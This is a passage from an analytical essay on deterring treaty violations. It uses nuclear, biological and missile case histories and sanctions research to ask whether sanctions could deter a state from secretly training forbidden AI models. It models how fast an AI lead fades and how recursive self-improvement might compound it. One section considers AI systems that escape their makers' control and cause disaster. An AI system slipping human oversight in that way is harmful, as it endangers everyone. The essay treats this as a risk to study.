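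Inspectors could not take away what Iraq's scientists had learned. In its monitoring plan, quoted by the Acronym Institute, the IAEA assumed that Iraq would know how to use any nuclear material it later obtained. Iraq still did not restart its nuclear programme, Charles Duelfer, the head of the Iraq Survey Group, concluded in findings reported by RFE/RL. According to PBS (2004), Duelfer told the Senate that Saddam Hussein's first priority after 1991 was to end the sanctions, and that he planned to resume work on forbidden weapons once they were gone. A penalty already in place can deter a second violation because the violator risks losing the chance to have it lifted.

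### The Soviet biological weapons programme

The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, forbids states to develop, produce or stockpile biological weapons, but it does not provide for routine inspections. The Soviet Union expanded its biological weapons programme at about the time it joined. It set up Biopreparat, a nominally civilian organisation that secretly worked on weapons based on anthrax, plague and smallpox.

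The first strong evidence of the Soviet biological weapons programme came in April 1979, when anthrax spores accidentally escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The United States demanded an explanation the following year. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and Western scientists argued for years about whether to believe them. In October 1989 Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute, defected to Britain and described the programme. By then, 14 years after the Biological Weapons Convention took effect, the programme employed tens of thousands of people and had plants ready to produce agents in bulk, so it was too late to prevent the build-up.

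The American and British ambassadors protested privately in Moscow seven months later, in May 1990. Both governments wanted Mikhail Gorbachev's cooperation on German unification and nuclear arms cuts, and a public accusation could have weakened him at home. Soviet officials denied having an offensive programme, though they let American and British experts visit four sites in January 1991. Boris Yeltsin admitted the violation in 1992, after the Soviet Union collapsed, and ordered the work to stop.

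The United States, Britain and Russia then began consultations and visits, which Roberts lists among the special arrangements governments have made for cases that were hard to resolve. The visits ended in the mid-1990s, and Russia never opened its main military biological laboratories to the other two countries. Neither country imposed sanctions. The United States instead paid to dismantle a large anthrax plant in Kazakhstan and to employ former weapons scientists on civilian research. This was sensible, since unemployed scientists might have sold their skills elsewhere, but other governments studying the episode would have seen little sign of a penalty.

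Since 2021, the US State Department has assessed in its compliance reports that Russia maintains an offensive biological weapons programme. If that is right, Russia kept part of what the Soviet Union gained from its violation. A new government came closest to reversing this in 1992, and it had its own reasons to break with the old one.

### North Korea's path to an arsenal

North Korea joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1985, but IAEA inspectors could not begin work there until 1992. According to a paper from Harvard's Belfer Center, the agency soon discovered that North Korea had failed to declare earlier nuclear activities. Its samples suggested that North Korea had extracted plutonium from reactor fuel more often than it admitted. In spring 1993, the agency's board reported the violation to the Security Council, which asked North Korea to cooperate but imposed no penalty.

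American intelligence agencies thought North Korea might have separated enough plutonium for one or two bombs before the inspectors arrived, so it had perhaps already secured part of the gain from its violation. The Clinton administration considered bombing the reactor site at Yongbyon in 1994, but a war could have devastated Seoul, which is within range of North Korean artillery. Iklé had expected a violator to deter a response in this way, and North Korea did so without a tested bomb.

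The United States chose to bargain, and under the Agreed Framework of October 1994, North Korea froze its known plutonium facilities in return for fuel oil and the promise of two power reactors. The freeze lasted eight years and broke down after American officials accused North Korea in 2002 of secretly working on uranium enrichment. North Korea expelled the inspectors, left the treaty and tested its first nuclear device in October 2006, thirteen years after the board's finding.

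The Belfer Center paper calls North Korea the only violator of the treaty that has succeeded in acquiring nuclear weapons, but does not count the case as a failure of inspection. That seems fair for the plutonium but less fair for the enrichment work, which advanced out of sight. North Korea did not show foreigners a working enrichment plant until November 2010, when it invited American scientists to Yongbyon.

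The Security Council imposed sanctions within a week of North Korea's first nuclear test in 2006, but it did not restrict most of the country's trade until 2016 and 2017. South Korea's trade agency estimates that North Korean exports then fell by about 86 percent in 2018. In 2006, a government that discounted the future at 10 percent a year would have given such a loss, if it expected it in ten years, less than 40 percent of the weight of an immediate one.

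By October 2026, twenty years after North Korea's first nuclear test, no penalty had made it give up its weapons. It had tested six devices by the end of 2017, and in 2022 it passed a law that called its nuclear status irreversible. SIPRI estimated that at the start of 2025 the country had about 50 warheads and enough material for up to 40 more. Russia, which had voted for the sanctions, signed a mutual defence treaty with North Korea in 2024 and received North Korean troops for its war against Ukraine.

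### Russia's 9M729 missile

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned American and Soviet, and later Russian, ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. Missiles of the same range launched from ships and aircraft remained legal, and the treaty let each side test them from a fixed launcher on land. Dan Coats, the American director of national intelligence, explained in November 2018 how Russia had used this exception. It first fired the 9M729 cruise missile from a fixed launcher to distances well over 500 kilometres, then from a mobile launcher to less than 500. By combining the two sets of tests, Russia developed a mobile missile of forbidden range. Coats said that the work had probably begun in the mid-2000s and that Russia had completed the flight tests by 2015.

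The United States raised its concerns about the 9M729 missile with Moscow in 2013 and formally declared a violation in July 2014, before Russia had deployed the missile. Washington spent most of the next three years on talks. Russia first said it did not know which missile the Americans meant, and later said that the 9M729 could not fly 500 kilometres. American generals confirmed in early 2017 that Russia had deployed it.

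The United States imposed the first penalty that December, restricting exports to two Russian companies involved in the programme. A year later, with NATO's support, it gave Russia 60 days to comply. The treaty ended on 2 August 2019, five years after the American finding. At that pace, Washington would have had to make its finding by early 2012 for the response to take effect before the deployment.

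Losing the treaty probably did Russia little harm, because its leaders had complained since at least 2007 that their neighbours could build such missiles freely. The American response was restorative, in Iklé's sense, but slow. The United States tested a ground-launched cruise missile 16 days after the treaty ended, but the army first sent its new launcher for such missiles overseas in April 2024, to the Philippines, with China in mind. Russia kept the 9M729, and in October 2025 Ukraine's foreign minister said that Russian forces had been firing it at his country.

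### How the four cases compare

| Violation | Progress when others were sure of it | From that finding to the main response | Cost to the violator | Gain kept? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq, nuclear weapons | Enrichment plants, but no bomb | None: war and embargo came first | Plants destroyed, almost 13 years of embargo | Only the knowledge |
| Soviet Union, biological weapons | Complete | 7 months to a private protest | Almost none | Partly, by the American assessment |
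| North Korea, nuclear weapons | Some plutonium, but no test | 13 years to UN sanctions | Most of its export trade, from 2017 | Yes |
| Russia, 9M729 missile | Flight-tested, but not deployed | 5 years to the treaty's end | Minor sanctions, loss of the treaty | Yes |

The Soviet case is the only one in which the finding clearly came after the violator had finished. North Korea and Russia still had years of work ahead, and other governments had time to act but could not agree on a response they were willing to risk. Slow responses did more than slow detection to let these two violations succeed. A future violator might reasonably conclude from these cases that it would have time to finish even if it were discovered early.

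Four cases are too few to estimate how often late discovery leads to punishment, especially since Moscow was responsible for two of them and the weapons, treaties and decades all differ. It is also hard to say how much the treaties added to the penalties. The coalition would have fought Iraq over Kuwait even without the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The United States wanted intermediate-range missiles in Asia whatever Russia did in Europe. The Security Council sanctioned North Korea for nuclear tests after it left the treaty, and India and Pakistan had earlier faced American sanctions for tests that broke no treaty.

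Roberts gives the treaties more credit in the Iraqi case. He thinks governments would not have had the will to impose such harsh terms on Iraq at the end of the war without worldwide arms-control rules. Governments might otherwise have freed Kuwait and left Iraq's laboratories alone.

### States that never started

Every case in the table is a failure of deterrence, because a state that forgoes a weapon for fear of punishment commits no violation. Matthew Fuhrmann, one of the reviewers in Saunders, Coe and colleagues (2019), *ISSF Roundtable XI-9*, compares the problem to judging traffic laws by the number of speeding tickets without knowing how many drivers slowed down because they expected a fine.

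Suppose twelve states would start a nuclear weapons programme if nobody could punish them. Nine trade heavily with the country that threatens sanctions and decide that the bomb is not worth losing that trade. The other three have little to lose, so they start programmes and continue them despite the sanctions. Someone who counts only the sanctions that were imposed will find that they failed all three times, although the threat stopped nine of the twelve states. This is a *selection effect*, because the threat affects which cases are counted. But the same three failures would appear if only three states had ever wanted a bomb and the threat had deterred nobody. To tell these possibilities apart, a researcher has to study the states that did not start a programme.

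In *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (2014), the political scientist Nicholas Miller tests whether the threat of American sanctions deters states from starting nuclear programmes. He uses a worldwide sample of countries from 1950 to 2000, a new list of American sanctions against nuclear programmes, and case studies of South Korea and Taiwan. The test relies on a change in American policy in the late 1970s, when Congress passed laws that made these sanctions much more likely and the United States began to impose them regularly. If the threat deters, states that depend on the United States should have become less likely to start a programme after the change, while states with few American ties should have had less reason to change their behaviour.

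Miller found that states that depended on the United States were less likely to pursue nuclear weapons once the policy was in place, and that the states that still pursued them were isolated regimes with little to lose. Nearly a dozen countries started programmes between 1960 and 1980, but only a couple more had done so by the time Miller finished his doctorate, according to a Brown University profile of him (*Nicholas Miller*). In his thesis, Miller (2014) attributes most of this decline to the deterrent effect of sanctions.

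Miller's 2018 book, *Stopping the Bomb*, finds that US sanctions against existing nuclear programmes succeeded in 3 of 22 cases, or about 14 percent. The failures include South Africa from 1975 to 1982, Pakistan in 1977 and 1978, and North Korea since 2002. Miller's argument predicts a low rate, because a government that starts a programme while expecting sanctions has already decided that it can bear them.

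The argument also predicts that imposed sanctions can still work on a government that did not expect them, or expected milder ones. South Korea and Taiwan had started their programmes before Congress passed the sanctions laws, and both gave way to American pressure. Iraq, and for a time Iran, backed down under broad international sanctions that they may not have foreseen.

The reviewers in the roundtable mostly accepted that the threat of sanctions had worked, but they doubted that Miller could separate its effect from other changes in the 1970s. Julia Macdonald pointed to the Nuclear Suppliers Group, in which exporting countries agreed to restrict sales of sensitive technology. Those restrictions made bombs harder to build, so some states may have been held back more by a lack of technology than by the threat of sanctions. Fuhrmann suspected that the comparison of years before and after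 1976 might also reflect the effects of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, although Miller found a similar pattern after allowing for treaty membership. Andrew Coe thought the book neglected the Soviet Union, which had cooperated with the United States to keep both countries' allies from getting the bomb.

States that depend on the United States often have its protection too, which gives them less need for a bomb. Protection cannot easily explain the timing, because many of these states already had it before 1976. It may explain why sanctions were enough to dissuade them afterwards.

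Unlike late punishment, the sanctions Miller studied could begin before a government had built a bomb. A nuclear programme usually takes many years, and the United States could impose sanctions as soon as it learned of one. South Korea and Taiwan faced pressure while they were still far from a bomb and could still stop. Miller's evidence therefore suggests that an expected loss of trade and protection can deter a government from starting a programme. It does not show how many of these governments would have gone ahead if they had expected to be punished only after they finished.

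Miller's *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (2017) found that states with civilian nuclear energy programmes had not been significantly more likely to pursue nuclear weapons, even though these programmes provide trained staff and equipment that could be used for weapons. Among states that did start a weapons programme, those with energy programmes were not significantly more likely to succeed. Miller argues that reactors attract foreign intelligence agencies and inspectors, and that the state has more to lose if suppliers cut it off. He found preliminary support for both claims. If he is right, a state can move technically closer to a weapon while becoming less likely to try for one.

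The deterrent effect may be weakening. Bell et al. (2023) attribute the success of American nonproliferation policy to the country's military, economic and nuclear-industrial power, and to a domestic consensus that made its commitments believable. *The Future of Nuclear Proliferation after the War in Ukraine* (Miller, 2024) is fairly optimistic about the spread of nuclear weapons but considers the declining power of American sanctions a danger. Governments have learned to insulate their economies, and some no longer trust the United States to keep its agreements.

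### Reversing a programme that already exists

Petrovics examined states that already had nuclear weapons programmes, so the study cannot measure how many states never started one. It covers 1945 to 2012 and compares ten policies that other governments used against these programmes, including sanctions, military threats, aid and cooperation agreements. Petrovics counted each state's plants for enriching uranium or extracting plutonium and recorded whether the state expanded or reduced them in the year after it faced a given policy. Most earlier work had recorded only whether a state started a programme, actively pursued a bomb or acquired one.

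Each observation is one state in one year. States cut back after 6.25 percent of the 208 observations with nuclear sanctions and 9.13 percent of the 668 without. They expanded after 16.35 percent of the observations with sanctions and 14.37 percent of those without. They also expanded after 23 percent of the observations with military threats, compared with 14 percent of those without, but only 26 observations included threats. States cut back 12 percent of the time when they had a nuclear cooperation agreement and 5 percent of the time when they did not.

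These raw percentages are weak evidence that sanctions backfire. If the sanctioned states had cut back as often as the others, there would have been about 19 reductions instead of 13, and a difference of six could easily be due to chance. Governments also tend to sanction the most determined states and to sign agreements with friendlier ones. Petrovics's explanation is still plausible. A state that wants a bomb because it feels threatened may want it more when others threaten it, while a lasting agreement may reassure it.

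Miller's book reached nearly the opposite conclusion, that rewards are less effective than sanctions at making a state stop. Coe was not persuaded, and thought the rewards in two of Miller's cases, France and Pakistan, had failed because both countries expected to receive them whatever they did. Miller and Petrovics also define success differently. Closing one plant for two years counts as a reversal in Petrovics's data, even though the state has not given up its programme.

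Neither study gives much reason to expect that punishment alone will reverse a finished violation. South Africa is the only country that has built nuclear weapons itself and then given them all up. It gave them up around 1990, as the Cold War and apartheid were ending, long after the sanctions that Miller counts as a failure. Libya gave up its programme in 2003 after secret talks with the United States and Britain, but that programme was at an early stage. Iraq's programme was also unfinished, and foreign inspectors had to destroy much of what the war had left.

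### What other states learned

Punishment might still be worthwhile if it discouraged imitators. Iraq's experience after 1991 was about as harsh a warning as any government could give, yet North Korea, Iran and Libya continued secret nuclear work during the following decade, and Syria secretly built a reactor, which Israel bombed in 2007. The warning may have deterred other governments, but they would have left no trace, so the selection effect hides them here too.

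No other country has acquired nuclear weapons in the twenty years since North Korea's first test, although its success could have tempted others to follow. Miller calculates that a new nuclear power has appeared about once every seven years on average, so this gap is unusually long. Coe argues from the earlier record that if the United States could stop most countries from getting the bomb even after six had it, one country's success cannot have been that hard to contain. The INF Treaty provides no evidence on whether other countries imitate a violator, because in practice it bound only Washington and Moscow.

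A government that studies these cases may conclude that it is safer to finish building nuclear weapons than to stop halfway, rather than learn to fear being caught. Saddam Hussein had ended his nuclear programme by 1991, but the United States invaded Iraq in 2003. NATO intervened in Libya in 2011, eight years after Muammar Gaddafi gave up his. North Korea completed its weapons and has not suffered an attack of that kind. Miller sees a growing pattern of countries being attacked after they restrained their nuclear ambitions. The wars had other causes, but an anxious government could still draw this lesson from them. In an earlier commentary, Miller (2019) recommended that governments give a state prompt and substantial sanctions relief once it accepts a bargain, and that they put nonproliferation ahead of their other disputes with it.

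## Whether gains in AI capability outlast sanctions

Iraq lost its enrichment plants but kept what its scientists had learned. A state that secretly trained a forbidden AI model would also gain several things, some easier for other governments to take away than others. To deter this, late punishment has to outweigh the gains the state keeps for as long as they stay valuable.

### The parts of an AI gain

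The most obvious part of the gain is the model's weights, which inspectors could not be sure of erasing. The weights lose value when rivals train a better model, and rivals might also steal them. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, judged that AI companies could not stop a well-resourced state from taking their weights and probably would not be able to soon. A theft could end the violator's lead, although the violator would still have its model.

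The violator also learns how to train such a model, and sanctions cannot take that knowledge away. Developers guard it closely. For example, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, studied how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the company wanted to remove information "that could accelerate other AI developers".

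An AI model may have designed a drug, written software or found flaws in a rival's computer systems before outsiders learn that the model exists. Its owner could keep using these results after losing the model and every chip. A software flaw is worth little once the rival repairs it, but a better weapon design may be useful for decades if the state has the materials and factories to build the weapon.

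Compute is the part of AI capability that sanctions can restrict most easily. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, point out that AI chips are expensive and specialised and that the most advanced development takes thousands of them. Their draft agreement would control exports of the chips and of the supplies needed to make them. Scher and Thiergart likewise consider the supply chain narrow enough to monitor. Other governments therefore have a better chance of cutting off a data centre's supply of equipment than of deleting a file. But an embargo mainly stops new chips. The violator can keep using its existing chips until they fail, and a state that makes its own is less vulnerable.

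What remains is the lead over rivals, which ends when they catch up. Sanctions can shorten it only by slowing the violator down.

### How fast a gain has to fade

Suppose a violation is worth 1 a year to the violator at first, and that this value fades at a steady rate f. If the violator discounts the future at a rate r, the whole gain has a present value of

1/(r + f).

A government that takes a long view might use a discount rate of 5 percent, half the rate in the earlier examples. If the gain halves every year, f is about 0.69 and the gain is worth 1.35 in total. If it never fades, f is 0 and the gain is worth 20. Five years of sanctions that cost the violator c a year have a present cost of about 4.42c. The sanctions outweigh the gain only if c is more than about 0.30 when the gain halves every year, or about 4.5 when it never fades.

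The table includes other rates of fading, as well as the case where sanctions start three years after the gain. Its figures apply to a violator who is certain to face sanctions. If the chance is only 50 percent, the required costs double.

| Time for the gain to halve | Present value of the gain | Annual cost needed, sanctions start at once | Annual cost needed, sanctions start after 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|
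| 4 months | 0.47 | 0.11 | 0.12 |
| 1 year | 1.35 | 0.30 | 0.35 |
| 3 years | 3.6 | 0.80 | 0.93 |
| 10 years | 8.4 | 1.9 | 2.2 |
| Never | 20 | 4.5 | 5.3 |

How quickly the gain fades matters much more here than how long sanctions are delayed. If the gain halves in less than about four years, five years of prompt sanctions can outweigh it while costing the violator less each year than the gain brought in the first year, which is a realistic aim for a trade embargo. If the gain is permanent, sanctions must cost several times the annual benefit each year, unless they also last indefinitely, in which case matching the annual benefit is enough. Even five years may be optimistic, since the United States lifted the last of its nuclear-test sanctions on India and Pakistan after little more than three. Three years of sanctions would have to cost 7.2 times the annual benefit each year to outweigh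 a permanent gain.

Sanctions on chips, unlike ordinary penalties, can make the violator's gain fade faster. A violator that keeps training new models may renew its lead each time rivals catch up, in which case the gain stays at 1 a year and is worth 20. If an embargo takes hold after two years and the lead then halves every year, the gain is worth only 3.1. Five years of other sanctions starting at the same time as the embargo would then need to impose a loss of 0.78 a year to deter the violation, compared with 5.0 if the violator could still buy chips.

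### How long AI leads have lasted

Some developers publish the weights of their models for anyone to download. The time these open-weight models take to match the best proprietary ones roughly indicates how quickly an AI lead fades. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) counts the days between each major open-weight model's release and the first day a publicly available proprietary model had reached the same score. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind at its release, and the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind. On 3 December 2026, the strongest open-weight model, the Chinese Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the strongest American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

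Other measures give similar figures. The research group Epoch AI combines many tests into one index, on which open-weight models have trailed by an average of four months since January 2026. Mozilla's *The state of open source AI* (2026) estimates a gap of about 4.4 months, using METR's data on the length of tasks that models can complete.

These figures may understate the leads. Raschka notes that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with models they kept private. Developers can also tune a model to tests with public questions. *How far behind are open models?* compares 17 tests and finds a gap of four to six months on those with public questions but eight to ten months on those with secret ones. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reports a gap of six to seven months in cybersecurity, which matters more to a rival government than most subjects.

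Leads among the top companies are short too. Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that Anthropic and OpenAI shared first place on Epoch AI's index in October 2026, and that Google's newest model had tied with another Anthropic model.

A single model's lead therefore seems to last between two and ten months. If a forbidden model gave its owner only that advantage, the violation would belong near the top of the table, and fairly mild sanctions would outweigh the gain. But the leaders have stayed ahead. Mozilla finds that the gap "resets every release cycle", and the newsletter Interconnects AI describes open models as being in "perpetual catch-up", because the best closed models keep making new and more valuable tasks possible. A developer who keeps training new models can therefore hold a lead for years.

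These companies are also racing freely, while the parties to an AI agreement would have stopped. A lead that lasts four months against competitors at full speed would last longer against governments that first had to discover the violation and restart their own programmes. Competitors can also train their models on a public model's answers, a technique called distillation, but they could not do this with a model that a violator kept secret. The lags of open-weight models are therefore probably a lower limit on the lead a successful violator could expect.

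### Why a lead may still be worth little

Even a long lead in AI benefits a state only if the state can use it. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue against the view that a state should race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that at least matches the most competent humans at every kind of mental work. Supporters of a race expect the winner to gain a *decisive strategic advantage*, enough superiority to take control of everyone else. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that a slight lead would be enough. If AI advances through a series of levels, a state at level 30 might dominate one at level 15 but not one at level 29.

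Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also doubt that anyone could get that far ahead. Greater computing power may bring diminishing returns, which would make catching up easier than pushing forward. Rivals can distil or steal what they cannot build, and if they feared domination, they might sabotage or bomb the leader's data centres. They also cite work by Jeffrey Ding and Allan Dafoe on earlier general-purpose technologies, which suggests that states are unlikely to turn AI advances into military dominance quickly. Military strength depends mainly on large numbers of important weapons, and factories take time to produce them.

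Slow adoption and fast diffusion reinforce each other, because a lead shrinks before the violator can use it. If a lead halves every year and the violator needs three years to put it to military use, the advantage will by then have shrunk to an eighth of its original size, with a present value of about 0.14. Five years of sanctions that imposed a loss of 0.03 a year would outweigh it, and they could start before the violator had gained anything.

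Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum express their doubts in a simple game between two states. Each gets 3 if neither races. They first assign 4 to a state that races alone, so it gains 1 by abandoning restraint. They then lower the 4 to 3 to account for the difficulty of achieving dominance. The gain from racing is then zero, and any expected penalty would deter it. They warn that the numbers only show which outcomes a state prefers, and a government that still expects dominance would value racing alone at 4.

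This argument is convincing if the violator wants to conquer its neighbours with better weapons, but weaker if the violator wants to use the model quickly. A state that has found flaws in its rivals' software can exploit them within days, without first building a fleet of drones.

Diffusion is a further problem for governments that rely on sanctions. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum discuss a 2025 proposal by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, who expect states to deter one another from building superintelligence by threatening to sabotage or attack any project that tries. They answer that such deterrence would probably slow AI but is "likely to be temporary". Algorithms and chips keep improving, so developers will eventually be able to surpass today's best models without a large data centre that others can find and disable.

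The same improvement weakens an embargo. According to Scher and colleagues, training DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10^24 operations. A facility running at 10^18 operations a second, a hundredth of the highest speed that Aguirre's proposal would allow, could repeat that run in about 46 days. A violator under embargo would not need to keep many chips, and better methods would let the same chips produce a more capable model each year. Chip sanctions are therefore likely to work best soon after an agreement begins.

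Temporary deterrence can still be valuable. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think it could allow time for safety research and political solutions. They put more hope in international cooperation, but concede that enforcement would have to be very strong and perhaps respond even to small violations. They mention severe economic sanctions as a starting point and note that concrete proposals are scarce.

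### Gains that compound

A capable model can help its developer build the next one, and if it helps enough, a head start grows instead of fading. Even the last row of the table may then be too low. Suppose a gain doubles every year for three years, until it is worth 8 a year, and then halves every year. Its present value is about 18, nearly that of a gain of 1 a year forever. A gain that kept growing by 5 percent a year or more would have an infinite present value at that discount rate, so no finite penalty could outweigh it.

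Some evidence suggests that AI has begun to speed up its own development. METR assessed Anthropic over 11 weeks and interviewed about 15 employees. Lorica (2026), summarising the assessment in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its previous pace. The estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times the previous pace, depending on how METR analysed the tests, and fell to 1.4 when METR included other companies' models. METR tentatively attributed about 80 percent of the current acceleration to help from AI and found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that a naive extrapolation would put full self-improvement less than a year away.

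Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, also described AI's help in building its successors as a major factor in his laboratory's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). If several laboratories speed up together, their leads in months don't necessarily grow, but the same lead in months can mean a larger gap in capability. At twice the old pace, a rival four months behind is missing as much progress as a rival eight months behind was before.

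A different kind of evidence comes from OpenAI's measurements of pretraining loss. In pretraining, the first stage of training, a model learns to predict text, and its *loss* measures how badly it predicts text it has not seen. Pachocki (2026) released the measurements in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, although he acknowledged that they would help competitors see where OpenAI stood. METR's Cotra and Denain (2026) calculated in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that the loss of OpenAI's models fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since February 2026, about seven times as fast.

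It is not clear that AI caused this jump. The LessWrong user gw (2026) points out in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years. Once it solved the problem, two years of ordinary human research and a stock of underused compute could have produced gains at the same time. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects the jump is a measurement artefact. Mowshowitz doubts this but adds that OpenAI admits its test set is small.

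Loss also leaves out much of what makes a model useful. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's reply to Pachocki, Kaplan (2026) explains that loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model learns to solve problems and write code. Two broader measures of capability show no break in trend like the one in OpenAI's loss, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). METR tentatively explains this difference by suggesting that models vary in how much they benefit from writing longer outputs.

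A secret head start would be much more valuable to a state thinking about cheating if AI produced the jump, because the state with the best model would then improve fastest. If the jump came from delayed human work, a rival could do the same work and catch up.

A perfect chip embargo would fix the violator's compute, so the question is whether AI can keep speeding up its own development without more chips. *Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026) describes this process as a loop in which a more capable model does more research work, which increases total research effort, which produces a still more capable model. METR's findings persuaded Davidson that the first step is much stronger than he had thought. He changed his mind less about the second, because researchers also need compute for experiments. The doubling at Anthropic rules out the view that a lack of compute makes extra research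 work nearly useless, but a shortage could still become serious later. Some new methods may also work only at a larger scale than the violator's chips allow.

The total gain depends heavily on the second step. Suppose that, with compute fixed, each advance leads to another that is 0.9 times as large. Starting from an advance of 10, the gains then add up to 100. If a shortage of chips for experiments weakens the second step by a third, each advance leads to one only 0.6 times as large, and the total is 25. If each advance leads to one at least as large, gains continue indefinitely in this model, and an embargo that only stops new deliveries comes too late. Other governments would have to take away or disable chips that the violator already had.

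Nobody yet knows which of these cases is closest to true, so a government's decision will depend on what it believes. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) argues that states are most likely to accept mutual monitoring if neither expects a small, temporary lead to become permanent. A state that expects its lead to become decisive has no reason to take part. States would therefore tend to sign agreements while they believe that leads fade, and that belief makes them easier to deter at first. If new evidence later persuades one of them that leads grow, the agreed penalties may be far too small to deter it, and the parties would have to raise them before it acts on that belief.

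### Gains that protect the violator

Some gains reduce the damage that punishment does. A powerful model might help a state under sanctions design substitutes for imports, disguise its trade or defend its computer networks. Suppose this help halves the damage from sanctions every year. Five years of sanctions would then do only about 30 percent of the damage they otherwise would. To outweigh a permanent gain, sanctions would have to do damage of 15 in the first year instead of 4.5.

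A model could also make other governments afraid to act. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe how AI might undermine nuclear deterrence, which depends on each side's ability to strike back after an attack. Better intelligence analysis could reveal where a rival keeps its missiles and submarines, and fast autonomous weapons could knock out its command posts. A state that could do this would have less reason to fear punishment of any kind. A violator might gain some protection even from a model that did not work, if other governments believed it did.

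Such protection is probably hard to obtain. To disable a large nuclear arsenal, the violator would need to find nearly every weapon, which requires the kind of large lead that Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think unlikely. Protection against economic sanctions needs a smaller advantage but takes time, because even with a perfect design for a substitute, someone still has to build the factory to make it.

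If other governments expect to lose the ability to punish the violator within two years, they also have more reason to act early than if they could punish it at any time. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accordingly list preventive war among the dangers of a race. Like other threats of a timely response, a threat to attack before then is more credible than a threat of later sanctions, but it only works if the other governments discover the project before the violator finishes it.

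### Systems that their makers cannot control

So far we have assumed that the violator controls what it builds. Scher and colleagues fear that a state or company that built superintelligence with methods like today's would lose control of it, and that people everywhere, including its builders, might die as a result. Kaplan, whose company develops AI models, writes that developers must not let AI improve itself without human oversight, because they are so uncertain about aligning it with human intentions. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that a decisive advantage requires somebody to remain in control, and they think very rapid self-improvement would make this less likely.

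Let b be the probability, in the violator's own estimate, that the violation leads to such a disaster, and C the cost of the disaster to the violator. If the model would otherwise bring a gain of G, the violator complies without any threat of punishment when

b ≥ G/(G + C).

A government that stands to make the permanent gain of 20 by cheating, and values the disaster at a loss of 200, will comply if it thinks the chance of disaster is at least 9 percent. Scher and colleagues report that many experts put the chance that future AI causes human extinction at around 10 percent, so a government that agreed with those experts would have no reason to cheat. A government that put the chance at 2 percent would still expect to gain 15.6, and five years of sanctions would have to cost it 3.5 a year to deter it.

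The government may also care only about the harm to itself. If it counted only a quarter of the loss, it would go ahead unless it thought the chance of disaster was at least 29 percent.

Believing in the danger may not be enough to deter a violation either. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has put the chance that something goes catastrophically wrong for civilisation at 10 to 25 percent, and Elon Musk has called AI a fundamental risk to civilisation, yet both run companies that build it. Scher and colleagues mention Musk's explanation that superintelligence would arrive even without him. A government that reasons this way counts only the danger that its own violation adds. If it expects an 8 percent chance of disaster from its rivals' projects and a 10 percent chance if it joins them, it weighs only the extra 2 percentage points against the gain.

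Monitoring can help here without any threat of punishment. If a government can see that no rival is building such a system, it has more reason to believe that its own compliance will avert the danger. Its rivals can also show it evidence that the system would be uncontrollable, although it may suspect them of exaggerating to keep it from getting ahead. If the government remains unconvinced and turns out to be wrong, later sanctions add little, because the disaster may leave nobody to impose them.

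## How much monitoring deters as the response window shrinks

A government that believes it could control a forbidden model may still comply if its rival is likely enough to find the project in time. Gan calculates how likely timely detection has to be during a pause in AI development, and what the monitoring would cost. The same monitoring deters less as the pause goes on, because a violator needs less and less time to finish.

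### The four outcomes

In Gan's model, two countries, a leader and a follower, agree to stop improving their AI models while they continue safety research, but each can secretly resume improving them. Each country values survival at 1 and full strategic control at 4. It subtracts the cost of its programme and allows for the chance of a disaster that would destroy everything it values.

| Outcome for a country | Share of control | Chance of disaster | Cost | Payoff |
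|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both pause (cooperation) | Half | 10% | 0.2 | 0.9 × 3 − 0.2 = 2.5 |
| It advances and its rival does not answer (unanswered breakout) | All | 20% | 0.8 | 0.8 × 5 − 0.8 = 3.2 |
| Both advance (open race) | Half | 40% | 0.8 | 0.6 × 3 − 0.8 = 1.0 |
| It waits while its rival advances | None | 20% | 0.2 | 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 = 0.6 |

All these payoffs are illustrative. Gan writes that no evidence guides the values assigned to survival and control, and also chose the other inputs by hand.

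Without monitoring, each country does better by advancing whatever its rival does. Advancing yields 3.2 instead of 2.5 if the rival pauses, and 1.0 instead of 0.6 if the rival advances. Both therefore advance and get 1.0 each, although both would prefer the 2.5 from a mutual pause.

Monitoring can change this. Let m be the average number of findings a month that the monitors would make if a country were cheating, and let w be the response window in months. The chance of at least one finding within the window is

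1 − e^(−mw).

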